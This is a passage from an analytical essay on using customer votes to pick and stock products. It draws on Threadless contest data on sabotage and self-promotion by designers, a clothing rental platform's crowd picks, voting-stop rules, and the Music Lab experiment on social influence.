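Sellers who know who their customers are can correct a mismatch between voters and buyers by reweighting the votes. In a hypothetical example, regular members cast 80 percent of the votes but account for 30 percent of sales. Occasional visitors cast the other 20 percent and account for 70 percent of sales.

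| Share of positive votes | Regular members | Occasional visitors | All votes counted equally | Weighted by share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 30% | 10% | 26% | 16% |
| Train | 20% | 22% | 20% | 21% |

The owl wins the plain vote, but the train wins once each group's votes count in proportion to what the group buys. Weighting the votes this way makes the result noisier, because it relies heavily on a small number of occasional visitors. With 900 votes on each design, the weighted score is about as reliable as a plain score from 350 votes. A seller should therefore first check whether the two groups rank the designs differently, because the weighting is unnecessary if they don't.

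Reweighting can't represent people who never vote. At Threadless, positive votes still predicted purchases by outsiders about as well as purchases by members who hadn't voted on the design. But those outsiders had chosen to shop at a site full of designs that its members liked, so a seller with a small, unusual community and a broad market has less reason to expect the same result.

Sellers could ask voters to answer on customers' behalf, but one study's result is not encouraging. Kaufman-Scarborough and colleagues asked about the "typical" department-store customer because earlier research had found that people's own intentions matched sales poorly. Their correlation for purchase likelihood was 0.04.

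A better check is to show a shortlist of about 20 designs to 100 or so likely customers from outside the community, recruited through an online panel or in a shop, and compare their ranking with the members'. If the two rankings are close, the seller can keep relying on the free votes. The seller should repeat the check every year or so, because the members who keep voting may gradually develop tastes that new customers don't share.

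## Keeping votes independent and honest

Votes can misrepresent voters' opinions in two ways. Voters may copy each other, so that a thousand votes hold far less information than a thousand independent opinions. Copying can also spread one early voter's mistake through the whole crowd, and averaging can't remove it. The second problem is that designers who vote in a contest they have entered have a reason to score their own entry too high and the others too low.

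### How Threadless designers scored their rivals

Riedl and colleagues looked for dishonest voting in more than 38 million scores that 74,525 designers gave to 154,086 designs in 511 weekly contests from 2001 to 2011. About 30 million of the scores came from designers with no entry of their own that week, and 7.8 million came from designers who were competing.

A single 0 proves nothing, because the voter may really dislike the design. The researchers therefore compared the same people in different weeks. Suppose a designer, Ana, gives 0 to 30 percent of designs in weeks when she has no entry and to 33 percent in weeks when she does. The extra three points could be sabotage, or the designs could have been worse in the weeks she entered. To separate the two, the researchers also compared Ana's scores with those that non-competing designers gave the same designs. In effect, their equation was

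chance of a 0 = Ana's usual harshness + the design's usual share of 0s + β × (1 if Ana is competing, 0 if not).

A positive β indicates sabotage. A similar equation for 5s measures self-promotion.

Designers scored their own work in three out of four entries, and 97 percent of those scores were 5s. They gave other people's designs an average score of 1.80.

Sabotage was harder to find. On average, designers were slightly kinder to their rivals, giving them a 0 about 0.8 percentage points less often than they would have in a week when they weren't competing. But the effect varied widely with skill, measured by the average score of a designer's earlier work. The table applies the published coefficients to weak designers (an average of 1) and strong ones (an average of 3).

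| Change in the chance of a 0 when competing | Rival is weak | Rival is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Voter is weak | −4.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Voter is strong | −1.6 points | +2.2 points |

Only strong designers facing strong rivals gave noticeably more 0s. Past winners were also more likely to sabotage and to be sabotaged. At the very top of the skill range, the researchers estimate an increase of up to 6 points, but this rests on little data, since fewer than 5,000 of the 18.8 million scores in this part of the study came from designers averaging 3.5 or more.

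Strong designers promoted themselves a little less than weak ones, who had more to gain from a 5. Designers who promoted themselves were also about 3 percentage points more likely to give rivals a 0, so most of those who voted strategically seem to have used both methods.

The researchers think being generous to harmless rivals made it easier for designers to excuse being unfair to dangerous ones. The votes can't show what designers were thinking, and a simpler explanation for the generosity is that people who have just submitted a design feel more sympathy for beginners.

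### Two rule changes in 2005

Designers chose which weeks to enter, so their scores in those weeks might have differed for reasons other than rivalry. The researchers used two sudden changes at Threadless to check for this.

On 12 July 2005 the company doubled the weekly prize from $500 to $1,000, and it announced the change the same day. If designers marked rivals down to win money, they should have done so more after the change. The researchers compared the six months before and after, using about 825,000 scores. Competing designers became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give a rival a 0, relative to non-competing designers. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if the prize had changed four weeks earlier.

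Even after the prize increased in July 2005, designers were still more lenient on average when competing than when not. Competing designers gave 0s about 3.7 percentage points less often before the increase, and about 1.5 points less often afterwards. The larger prize therefore reduced generosity on average, and probably increased sabotage among the strongest designers. It also seems to have attracted better work, as the average score from non-competing designers rose from 1.18 to 1.39.

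The other change came on 29 April 2005, when Threadless began removing designs before their seven days were up if they had 100 votes and an average below 1.5. This gave designers a reason to vote for their own work sooner if they wanted to keep it in the contest, but not if they were giving it a 5 only out of pride. Designers' votes for themselves came on average 43 percent of the way through the sequence of votes on their design in the ten weeks before the change, and 25 percent of the way through in the ten weeks after.

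This is good evidence that designers knew their own votes could help. It doesn't show that they thought their work deserved less than a 5, since a designer who believed it did deserve a 5 would also want to avoid early removal. One such vote has little effect anyway, because among 100 votes, a 5 saves a design only if the other 99 average at least 1.465.

The voting rules changed less than eleven weeks before the prize increased, so the six months before the increase include some weeks under the new rules. Those rules gave designers another reason to score rivals 0 early, and might explain part of the effect that the researchers attribute to the prize.

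### Why a strong rival is the better target

Riedl and colleagues built a simple model of a contest to predict what selfish designers would do. Each voter gives each design between 0 and 1 point, and one designer wins the prize by a kind of weighted lottery:

chance of winning = points for the designer's own entry ÷ points for all entries.

In their example, the prize is $5,000. Ten strong designers submit work that deserves 0.8 (four stars), and 30 weak designers submit work that deserves 0.2 (one star). Another 100 people vote without competing. If all 140 people vote honestly, each strong design gets 112 points and each weak one gets 28, for a total of 1,960 across the 40 designs. A strong designer's chance of winning is 112/1,960, or about 5.7 percent.

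If that designer gives a strong rival a 0, the total falls by 0.8 points and their chance rises to 112/1,959.2. Multiplied by $5,000, the increase is worth about 12 cents. Giving a weak rival a 0 lowers the total by only 0.2 points and is worth about 3 cents. The table shows the gains from a single dishonest vote when everyone else votes honestly.

| Dishonest vote | Gain to a strong designer | Gain to a weak designer |
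|---|---|---|
| 0 for a strong rival | 12 cents | 3 cents |
| 0 for a weak rival | 3 cents | 1 cent |
| Top score for own design | 48 cents | $2.01 |

Marking down a strong rival helps a designer four times as much as marking down a weaker one, because there are four times as many points to take away. Giving one's own design a top score helps more than either kind of sabotage, because sabotage also improves every other competitor's chances. Weak designers gain the most from self-promotion because an honest score for their own design would be low.

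The model also assumes that dishonesty burdens designers, for example through guilt or the effort of finding the right target. If that burden is worth between about 6 and 23 cents per act of sabotage, the model predicts that everyone promotes themselves and strong designers mark each other down, with no other sabotage. This is close to what happened at Threadless, but the model does not explain why designers there were kind to weak rivals. It also understates how pointless it was to mark weak rivals down. Threadless chose from the top scorers rather than holding a lottery, so a design that deserved one star had almost no chance of winning.

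### How far rivals can move a score

Competing designers gave each design about 50 scores on average (7.8 million scores for 154,086 designs). The designs that Mukherjee and colleagues studied received about 900 votes each on average, so competing designers cast roughly one vote in eighteen. This is approximate because the two studies cover slightly different years.

A strong design might have an honest average of 2.9 from 900 votes, 50 of them from rivals. If all 50 rivals gave it a 0 instead, its average would fall by 50/900 × 2.9, or 0.16, to 2.74. If rivals gave 0s only 6 percentage points more often than usual, the largest increase the researchers estimated, there would be three extra 0s and the average would fall by 0.01.

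How far 0s from rivals push a design down the ranking depends on how tightly the designs' average scores are bunched. Suppose the averages of a typical week's 407 designs follow a bell curve centred on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A design with an average of 2.9 would be in about ninth place, close to the typical rank of a printed design. If every rival gave it a 0, it would drop to about 19th. Three extra 0s would lower it by less than half a place.

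Friends can distort a design's score more than rivals can. A designer's own 5 would raise the same average by only 0.002, but 50 friends who each gave a 5 would raise it by 0.11 and lift the design to about fifth place. They would distort a count of positive votes even more. The fox design in the earlier example had 250 positive votes, and 50 more from friends would raise its forecast revenue by about 26 percent.

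### Did the winners change?

Riedl and colleagues re-ranked the designs in each contest after removing the suspect scores. Removing self-promotion changed the top-ranked design in 7 of the 511 contests. Removing all scores from competing designers changed the top-ranked design in 12 percent of contests and caused at least one change among the top three in 48 percent.

Taken alone, these figures exaggerate the effect, because removing any votes will reorder designs with similar scores. In an appendix, the researchers removed the same number of scores from randomly chosen voters and repeated this 500 times. On average, a different design came first in 10.7 percent of contests, just over one percentage point below the 12 percent.

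The difference was larger in close contests, where removing competitors' scores changed the winner 25 percent of the time, compared with 13.8 percent for random voters. Strategic votes therefore probably changed some results, but only where the leading designs had nearly equal scores.

Even this may overstate the harm. The study covers only designers' scores. Competing designers cast about a fifth of those but only about one in eighteen of all votes, so if the researchers re-ranked designs using only designers' scores, they gave rivals too much influence. Threadless also printed several designs a week, so a change in first place often didn't affect which shirts went on sale. On the other hand, the study can't detect votes from designers' friends or from second accounts that never submitted a design.

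Sabotage may also have affected whether designers entered again. The weakest fifth of designers were about 16 percent less likely to enter the next contest if they had received one standard deviation more sabotage than average, while the strongest fifth were about 12 percent more likely to. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers found fierce competition exciting. They advise companies not to eliminate strategic voting entirely. But Threadless never revealed individual scores, so designers couldn't know that a rival had given them a 0. The link between sabotage and returning may come from something else about the designs that attracted such votes, so it is a weak reason to tolerate dishonest scores.

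### When voters can see what others think

The best evidence on copying comes from a randomised experiment on a social news site, where users vote comments up or down. The researchers, including Taylor (2013), started some new comments with a false upvote and others with a false downvote, then tracked the later votes. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, a false upvote made positive votes 32 percent more likely and raised the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. A false downvote had no overall effect, because some users copied it and others voted up to correct it.

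The effect varied in size by topic, and it was measured on news comments, not T-shirts. But if T-shirt voters also copy early praise and partly offset early criticism, a designer who gets a few friends to vote first can gain more than a rival can take away with an early 0 when the seller shows running scores.

What voters see first also affects their choices. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* found, in an experiment with paid online workers, that showing earlier recommendations affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position and content did. According to Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Votes as Social Judgement* (2020), voters on question-and-answer sites may use an author's reputation as a shortcut for judging the answer. Threadless voters could do the same, since the site showed each designer's username beside their work.

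### The change of January 2011

Threadless began showing members a design's average score after they had scored it, to get them to vote more. Tanaka and colleagues studied more than 35 million votes from about 286,000 voters, covering the two years before the change and the six weeks after it. They divided voters into three groups: regular voters, who voted on several days; one-day voters, who scored several designs on a single day; and one-time voters, who voted only once.

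For each group, they fitted two models of the daily figures, one assuming a single lasting shift and the other allowing the effect to change over time.

| | Regular voters | One-day voters | One-time voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scores a day | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Average score | Fell by 0.16 at first in one model, no detectable change in the other | No detectable change | No detectable change |
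| Standard deviation of scores | Fell by 0.03 in one model, no detectable change in the other | Rose by 0.04 in one model, no detectable change in the other | No detectable change |

The change did not clearly produce more votes. Regular voters gave an estimated 5,700 extra scores a day, compared with a daily total of about 44,000, but the day-to-day variation was too large to tell this increase from chance.

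The fall in regular voters' scores was probably brief. In the model where it appeared, about 85 percent of the effect carried over from each day to the next, so a fading effect would have halved in about four days. An effect that was building up would eventually have lowered the average score by more than a full point, and a drop that large would very likely have shown up in the other model too.

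Members saw a design's average score only after scoring it themselves, so they couldn't copy it. But someone who scored designs every day would quickly learn that most averages were low and might become stricter with later designs. That would explain why only regular voters' average changed, and why their scores may have moved closer together. In their discussion, the researchers wrote that regular voters' scores became more varied and one-day voters' scores less varied, which contradicts the signs in their table. The study also had no comparison group, so other events on the site in those weeks could have affected the results.

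### Hiding scores and shuffling designs

Hiding running scores is the remedy with the strongest evidence, which comes from the randomised experiment on comments. Voters may enjoy the process less and vote less often, though Threadless did not clearly gain votes when it showed the averages. Showing an average after each vote also lets designers score their own work, see how it is doing, and call in friends if it is falling behind.

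Showing designs in random order costs almost nothing. It protects late entries and spreads the votes evenly, so the scores are equally reliable. A seller who holds a second round for the leading designs can shuffle those too.

Hiding designers' names until the vote is over is also easy, and Minted already does it. But a well-known designer's name may help sell a shirt, so a seller who prints or advertises the name might want to measure its effect separately.

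### Leaving out rivals' votes

A seller should remove designers' votes for their own designs, because these carry almost no information. For votes on rivals, the simplest rule is to let designers vote on everything but leave out their scores in any contest they have entered. Their scores in other contests can still count.

If 50 of 900 voters are rivals, excluding their votes increases the margin of error by only about 3 percent. This rule may upset designers who enjoy voting, and it won't stop anyone who opens a second account. The re-ranking test suggests that the benefit is small in most weeks and larger in close contests. Counting rivals' votes at half weight would keep some of their information and halve the bias they introduce, but nobody has tested whether this improves a sales forecast.

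### Why trimming works badly here

Some judges' panels drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging, to limit the influence of extreme votes. A seller could likewise remove the top and bottom 10 percent of each design's scores, but this doesn't work on a scale where many honest voters give 0.

The moth design in the earlier example averaged 2.05 across 1,000 votes, of which 150 were 5s and 300 were 0s. Trimming 10 percent of the votes from each end removes 100 of each and lowers the average to 1.94. The boat, which had the same average but fewer extreme scores, falls only to 2.00. Trimming puts the boat ahead, although the Threadless elasticities imply that the moth would earn about twice as much.

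Trimming doesn't stop saboteurs either. If rivals add 50 more 0s to the moth, its plain average falls by 0.10 but its trimmed average falls by 0.12, because trimming still removes only a fraction of the 0s and now also removes a few more 5s. Trimming works better for small panels, where one extreme score can stand out. With hundreds of votes, a seller is better off looking for suspicious voters than for suspicious scores.

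### Detecting organised voting

Sellers can record how each voter reached a design. If 850 members who came across it in the random order gave it an average of 2.3, and 100 people who followed the designer's link gave it 4.6, the combined average is 2.54. The random-order average of 2.3 is the fair one for comparing designs. The votes from the link are still useful to store, because a designer with many supporters may sell more shirts, but they measure the size of the designer's following rather than how much the public likes the design.

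The seller can also look for groups of new accounts that give one design a 5 and then leave, or for voters who score only a few strong rivals. It could count a person's votes only after they have scored, say, 20 randomly chosen designs, which would make a campaign by 50 friends much more work.

Stricter rules also change who votes. *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?* (Kostakos, 2009) compared three sites with different requirements for voting. Registered users of IMDb, the film database, could rate a film with one click. Amazon required a written review, and BookCrossing, a site for sharing used books, required a code from a label in the book. The share of items with only one vote was 7 percent on IMDb, 23 percent on Amazon and 58 percent on BookCrossing. The most active 5 percent of users cast more than 30 votes each on BookCrossing, but as few as 8 on Amazon. The sites also differed in size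 and subject, so the rules may not explain all of these differences. Still, a seller who makes voting harder should expect fewer votes, with a larger share of them from enthusiasts.

Minted says in *What is the Live Design Feed* that an algorithm removes biased votes, but it does not explain how the algorithm works. This secrecy makes the filter harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether honest votes are removed. When Minted added a public page where shoppers could vote on new designs, it kept those votes out of the contest scores and planned to monitor and validate them before making any change. Other sellers could take the same precaution when they add a new source of votes.

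Staff can also act as a final check. Woot, an online shop that runs T-shirt contests, first tried letting the public choose only the first-place design, while its art directors chose second place and a guest editor chose third (Cleveland, *Shirt.Woot's Shaking Up The Derby!*). In March 2019 it gave editors the final decision on all winners, with votes still playing a major part, and said this would protect the contest's integrity (Woot, *From the Shirt Desk*, 2019). In the replies, members mentioned earlier ballot-stuffing and artists who won through large followings, but one worried that a beginner with a great design could no longer rely on votes alone. Woot has not published sales figures showing whether its editors chose better-selling shirts than the voters had.

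## Turning votes into production orders

A seller who has picked a design still has to decide how many copies to make. Ordering too many means discounting the leftovers, and ordering too few means turning customers away. A design with more enthusiastic voters probably justifies a larger order.

Suppose a shirt costs $8 to make and sells for $20, and leftover shirts are worthless. Each extra shirt earns $12 if it sells and loses $8 if it doesn't, so it is worth making as long as its chance of selling is above 40 percent (8/20). If the sales forecast from the votes is 800, with the same spread of errors as at Threadless (0.65 on the log scale), there is a 40 percent chance that customers will want more than about 940 shirts, so the best order is about 940. If each shirt cost $14 to make, its chance of selling would have to be above 70 percent, and the best order would be about 570. More accurate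 votes would bring both orders closer to 800, to about 885 and 650 with a spread of 0.4.

### Votes at a clothing rental platform

The best evidence on votes and stock comes from *Be the Buyer*, a study by Leela Nageswaran, Yu Kan and Uttara Ananthakrishnan of an American clothing rental platform. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, keep a set of clothes for up to a month, and then exchange it for another. An earlier version is a chapter of Kan's 2024 dissertation, *Investigating the Impact of Digital Transformation*.

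In October 2021 the platform began asking subscribers to vote on clothes it was thinking of buying. They could mark each item "Favorite" or "Dislike", or skip it. They got no reward and never saw the results. A total of 2,973 subscribers had voted on 3,192 items by July 2022. The platform bought the 396 items, about one in eight, that passed thresholds for both the number of favourites and their share of the votes. Staff chose another 2,393 items in the usual way.

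The platform's 52 clothing categories, such as maxi dresses, got crowd picks at different times. Five categories had them in October 2021, nine more were added in November and ten in January, and the total reached 47 by July. The researchers could compare categories that had crowd picks with categories that did not have them yet. For example, suppose rentals per new item rose from 3 to 5 in maxi dresses after the first crowd pick, and from 3 to 3.5 over the same months in categories without crowd picks yet. The estimated effect would be 2 − 0.5, or 1.5 rentals per new item.

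Kan estimates that crowd picks raised a category's average by 1.84 rentals per new item in the first 14 days and by 4.30 in the first three months. Before a category had its first crowd pick, its rentals had followed much the same trend as those in other categories. Nageswaran, Kan and Ananthakrishnan's *Online Appendix to "Be the Buyer"* repeats the analysis using only categories that never had a crowd pick as the comparison, a small group of about five. The effects are 0.40 on the log scale for 14 days and 0.57 for three months, or increases of roughly 49 and 77 percent.

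These effects seem too large for the votes alone to have caused. In Kan's item-level comparison, subscribers rented each crowd pick 1.79 more times on average than each staff pick in the first 14 days. But only one in seven of the items bought after the launch was a crowd pick, so that advantage would raise the average for all items by about 0.25 rentals, not 1.84. Crowd picks made up a larger share of purchases in some small categories, but probably not by enough to account for the difference. Staff picks in the same categories must also have done better, perhaps because staff learned from the votes or because something unrelated improved. Subscriber growth does not explain the effects, since Kan found similar results when counting only people who had joined before the launch.

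The comparison of individual items is therefore a better guide to what the votes achieved, though it isn't a pure test of the crowd's judgment against the staff's. The platform put items into the vote at random but bought only the most popular eighth. Kan does not say how many items staff considered for each one they bought, so the crowd may simply have had more to choose from.

### Better items or more copies?

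The platform also bought more copies of the crowd picks. The table combines Kan's estimated gaps with the averages for all items bought after the launch. The average for rentals per copy comes from the online appendix.

| | Staff picks | Crowd picks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies bought | 4.9 | 7.9 | +60% |
| Rentals in first 14 days | 3.6 | 5.4 | +49% |
| Rentals in first three months | 8.8 | 13.8 | +57% |
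| Rentals per copy in first six months | 2.7 | 2.9 | +8% |

Crowd picks had about 60 percent more copies and about 50 to 60 percent more rentals. The number of copies limits rentals, especially in the first two weeks, when subscribers still have many of the clothes at home. Most of the extra rentals therefore could not have happened without the extra copies.

The votes may still have been useful. If crowd picks had been no more popular than staff picks, the extra copies would normally have spent more time on the shelf, and rentals per copy would have fallen. Instead, rentals per copy rose by about 8 percent, so the crowd probably did choose items that more subscribers wanted. Alternatively, the platform may have been buying too few copies of everything. Extra copies of any item would then have been rented just as often, and the votes would have helped mainly by leading the platform to buy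 more. The platform could have tested which explanation was right by buying extra copies of some randomly chosen staff picks.

The platform bought the extra copies without reducing the number of styles, and it paid about the same price per copy. It must therefore have spent more in total or bought fewer copies of the staff picks. If it bought fewer copies of the staff picks, the table exaggerates how much better the crowd picks did.

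Among the crowd picks, items with more favourable votes were rented more often. The median item had 63 percent favourites. Subscribers rented items above the median 1.5 more times in 14 days, and 3.1 more times in three months, than items below it. In the appendix, the same gaps are 0.20 and 0.17 on the log scale, or about 22 and 19 percent. But the platform also bought about two more copies of items with many favourites, which could explain most of the difference. Neither version of the study shows whether the items with the most favourites had more rentals per copy. On the other hand, the platform had already rejected the least popular items, which makes votes look less informative than they are.

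Individual votes also matched later behaviour. When subscribers clicked on a crowd pick that they hadn't marked either way, they rented it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for items they had marked as favourites and about 12 percent for items they had disliked. A dislike was therefore a stronger signal of a subscriber's own rentals than a favourite was.

Crowd picks were also more likely to come from brands new to the platform, with odds about 2.5 times as high as for staff picks. Kan suggests relying on staff for familiar brands and giving votes more influence over new ones.

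### How votes narrow the range of demand

Nageswaran and colleagues use a simple model to explain why votes led the platform to buy more copies. Suppose the platform has 10,000 users and knows only that between 0 and 10 percent of them will want an item, with every share equally likely. Demand could then range from 0 to 1,000 users, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 289.

Now 2,000 users vote truthfully, and 150 of them mark the item as a favourite. The platform counts those 150 as certain and remains as unsure as before about the other 8,000. Demand is now between 150 and 950, with an average of 550 and a standard deviation of 231. The platform is still uncertain about only 80 percent of users, so the variance falls to 0.8², or 64 percent, of its former value.

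The best number of copies in the model is

(M/T) × e^(−cU/(pNT)),

where M is the highest possible demand, U is the width of the range of demand, N is the number of users, T is how many times subscribers can rent each copy, c is the cost of a copy, and p is the revenue per user when everyone who wants the item can get it. With a cost of $40, four rentals per copy and revenue of $1 per user, the platform should buy 92 copies without the vote and 107 with it. The highest possible demand is slightly lower after the vote, at 950 users instead of 1,000, which on its own would reduce the order. But the narrower range also reduces the risk of buying copies that nobody rents, and in this example that matters more.

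The model probably understates the value of a vote among typical users, because it leaves out the information their votes give about users who didn't vote. If the 2,000 voters were a random sample, their 7.5 percent approval would let the platform predict demand among the other 8,000 to within about 50 users either way. In practice, voters may differ from other users, and someone who likes an item may never rent it.

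The model is also a poor guide to whether to buy an item at all. It gives every item the same potential revenue, however many people want it, so a popular item just costs more to stock. The model's condition for buying an item becomes harder to meet as the number of favourites rises, which is the opposite of the platform's own rule.

### When to stop the vote

A longer vote gives the seller more information, but it delays sales, and some voters lose interest while they wait. Araman and Caldentey (2016), in *Crowdvoting the Timing of New Product Introduction*, model a seller that doesn't know whether a product is strong or weak and updates its estimate as favourable votes arrive.

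Suppose a strong product attracts ten votes a day and a weak one attracts five, and the seller starts with even odds. After t days and n votes, the odds that the product is strong are 2^n × e^(−5t) to 1. Each vote doubles the odds, and each day without a vote divides them by about 150. After two days, the chance that the product is strong is about 4 percent with 10 votes, 60 percent with 15 and 98 percent with 20.

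The best rule is to launch the product if its chance of success rises above an upper limit and drop it if that chance falls below a lower one. The limits depend on the cost of launching, the cost of delay, and how quickly votes separate strong products from weak ones. If delay is expensive or votes provide little information, the seller should decide without a vote.

Most sellers instead stop on a set date or after a set number of votes. Araman and Caldentey calculated how much expected profit these simpler rules would lose compared with the best one. In the table, "average" is the average loss across all the seller's possible starting beliefs, and "worst" is the largest loss for any of them.

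| | Set date: average loss (worst) | Set number: average loss (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak product sells 20% as fast as a strong one, voters bring little revenue | 0.4% (3.2%) | 0.5% (4.5%) |
| Weak product sells 20% as fast, voters bring a lot of revenue | 3.3% (13.0%) | 5.0% (26.9%) |
| Weak product sells 80% as fast, voters bring a lot of revenue | 1.8% (2.4%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

Ending the vote on a set date works better when the seller has little idea how well the product will sell, because a weak product can take a very long time to reach a set number of votes. Ending it at a set number of votes works better when the seller can already roughly predict demand and runs the vote mainly to collect advance orders. When few voters go on to buy, using a set date loses very little.

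Chicago Booth's *How Businesses Should Use Crowdvoting* gives the example of Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, which took pre-orders on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in August 2012. In one month, 9,522 people pledged almost $2.5 million, ten times the company's goal. Oculus had set a deadline, but according to the article, a flexible rule can do much better in cases like this, where demand is uncertain and many voters are ready to pay.

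The flexible rule is harder to use in a contest with hundreds of designs. The model covers one product at a time and counts only favourable votes, so a design that more people see will look stronger. For a T-shirt seller who uses votes only for information, a fixed week of voting with equal exposure for every design is simpler and probably works almost as well. Sellers should avoid ending a vote informally as soon as a design looks good, since that tends to select designs that are having a lucky run of votes.

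### Setting a threshold

Lego Ideas requires each proposal to reach a fixed threshold of 10,000 supporters. Reaching it shows that many people are interested, which matters when each new product has high fixed costs. But the count also depends on how many people saw the proposal and how hard its designer campaigned. It doesn't show whether the supporters were half of everyone who saw the proposal or one in a hundred.

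The rental platform reduced this problem by requiring a minimum share of favourites as well as a minimum number. A share alone is unreliable when there are few votes. With a threshold of 60 percent, an item that half of users like would pass about one time in four with 20 votes, but only about three times in 1,000 with 200 votes.

A new seller can set a vote threshold by working backwards from costs. If a design has to sell 600 copies to cover its fixed costs, and earlier designs sold about three copies per positive vote, the starting threshold is 200 positive votes. Because sales vary, about half of the designs exactly at the threshold would still lose money, so a cautious seller should set it higher. Copies sold per vote will also change if the site gains voters faster than customers, so the seller needs to update the threshold regularly.

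### Customers who vote strategically

Customers, like rival designers, can have a reason to misstate their opinions. A customer who thinks a shirt is worth $12 may vote for it at $25, hoping that the shop will later cut the price. Voting is free, and an extra product in the shop can't hurt the customer. Someone willing to pay $25 may not bother to vote, since one vote in a thousand rarely changes the result.

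Marinesi and Girotra's *Information Acquisition Through Customer Voting Systems* (2013) studies customers who think ahead like this. According to Araman and Caldentey's summary, when a seller uses votes to decide whether to develop a product, a large enough discount during the voting phase makes them an effective way to learn what customers will pay. A discount that only voters can use gives likely buyers a reason to vote but is worth nothing to people who would never buy.

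The right discount for voters depends on how many of them come back to buy. In Araman and Caldentey's model, if no voters buy, the seller should offer them a price of zero, because the offer speeds up voting and costs nothing. This case is unrealistic, since real voters would come back for a free shirt. As more voters return to buy, the best price for them rises towards the one that would earn the most from voters alone.

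Votes on the rental platform matched later rentals even though voters got no discount. But subscribers had another reason to vote honestly, because they could rent any winning item within their normal monthly fee. Shoppers who have to buy the winning item lack that incentive, so the result may not apply to an ordinary shop.

### When voting creates the demand

Taking part in a vote can also make people want the winning products more. *The Psychological Effects of Empowerment Strategies on Consumers' Product Demand* (Fuchs, Prandelli and Schreier, 2010) reports four experiments with 875 people that tested this. One involved 264 students and a T-shirt brand that would sell five new designs a week. One group rated 20 designs from Threadless and learned that the ratings would decide which five went on sale. A second group rated the same designs but learned that the company would choose. Two other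 groups gave no ratings, and only one of them saw the 20 designs. A week later, everyone could bid real money for one of the five winners.

Across the experiments, people with the power to choose showed stronger demand for the products than others did, although they rated them no better. Taking part made them feel that the products were partly theirs. The effect shrank when the result didn't match their preferences or when they didn't feel competent to choose.

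Voting can raise sales without predicting them. Suppose a shop introduces voting, and each voter becomes 20 percent more likely to buy from the winning designs. Sales to voters will rise even if their votes don't predict what other customers want. A seller who compares revenue before and after voting began would wrongly credit the crowd's judgment for the increase.

At Threadless this effect can't have been large, because the people who scored a given design accounted for only about 2 percent of its revenue. Even if voting had raised their purchases by half, it would have added less than 1 percent to the total. On the rental platform, Nageswaran and colleagues removed all rentals by people who had marked a purchased item as a favourite. The estimated effect of crowd picks on the remaining rentals was still about 27 percent over 14 days and 45 percent over three months (0.24 and 0.37 on the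 log scale). These are category estimates, so they probably include some improvement that had nothing to do with votes, but they suggest that the voters' own enthusiasm was not the main cause.

People who never voted may also respond to knowing that customers were involved. Kan cites field experiments in which products sold better with a label crediting customers with the idea. The review *The psychological and behavioral consequences of customer empowerment in new product development* calls the findings in this area inconsistent and criticises researchers for not separating customers who take part from those who only observe.

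Voting may also help a seller keep its customers. The rental platform's users wrote 1.1 more reviews a month after they started voting, and voters' odds of canceling were about 24 percent lower than non-voters'. But voting may not have caused the difference in cancellations, because keen subscribers are more likely to vote and those who stay longer have more chances to vote. Voters also waited longer between votes as time went on, and there was weak evidence that they wrote fewer reviews when the platform repeatedly went against their votes.

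To measure separately how well votes predict sales and how much voting increases them, a seller can show each design to a random half of its members during the vote. If those members later buy more of a winning design than the other half does, voting on it or just seeing it early increased demand. The seller can then use sales to the other half and to outsiders to check whether the votes predicted which designs would sell.

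## How far any forecast made before release can go

Part of a design's success may depend on chance events after the vote closes. If shoppers copy each other, a shirt that happens to sell well in its first week will keep selling because of those early sales. No vote can predict which shirt will get that lucky start, even with better questions and more voters. To measure this limit, researchers would need to launch the same products several times, which a real market never allows.

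### The same 48 songs in separate worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website called Music Lab to offer 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers and young adults. The researchers excluded bands that had toured widely, and two experts in popular music recognised none of the remaining bands.

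Visitors picked a song from a list, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it free. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and each world developed separately.

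The researchers ran the experiment twice, first showing each visitor the songs in a random order. In the second version, the worlds with visible counts listed the most downloaded songs first. The table reports inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets them all. The Gini figures come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), and the top songs' shares come from *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009).

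| | Experiment 1 (random order) | Experiment 2 (most downloaded first) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, worlds with visible counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Top song's share of downloads, independent world | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Top song's share, worlds with visible counts | 5.4% to 9.7% | 12.8% to 19.3% |

Visible counts made the hits bigger, especially when the page also put them at the top. In the second experiment, a visitor had almost a 50 percent chance of listening to the current favourite and about a 5 percent chance of listening to a song in the middle of the ranking.

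The counts also made the hits vary more from world to world. The researchers measured this variation as the average gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. In both experiments, the gap was larger between worlds with visible counts than between two random halves of the independent world. Among the worlds with visible counts, the gap was about 50 percent larger in the second experiment than in the first, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

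Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its popularity among listeners who couldn't see what others had downloaded. When listeners could see download counts, the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts repeated the second version with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international. In the worlds with visible counts, success was about as unequal among songs as before, but each song's success seemed to vary less from world to world. These participants each listened to about twice as many songs, which the researchers suspect kept good songs from going unnoticed.

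### The ceiling on a forecast

Suppose that a design's log sales are the sum of two parts. One is its appeal, meaning everything about its sales that someone could in principle know before release. The other is luck, which is different in each world. Two worlds have only the appeal in common, so the correlation between their sales is

c = variance of appeal ÷ (variance of appeal + variance of luck).

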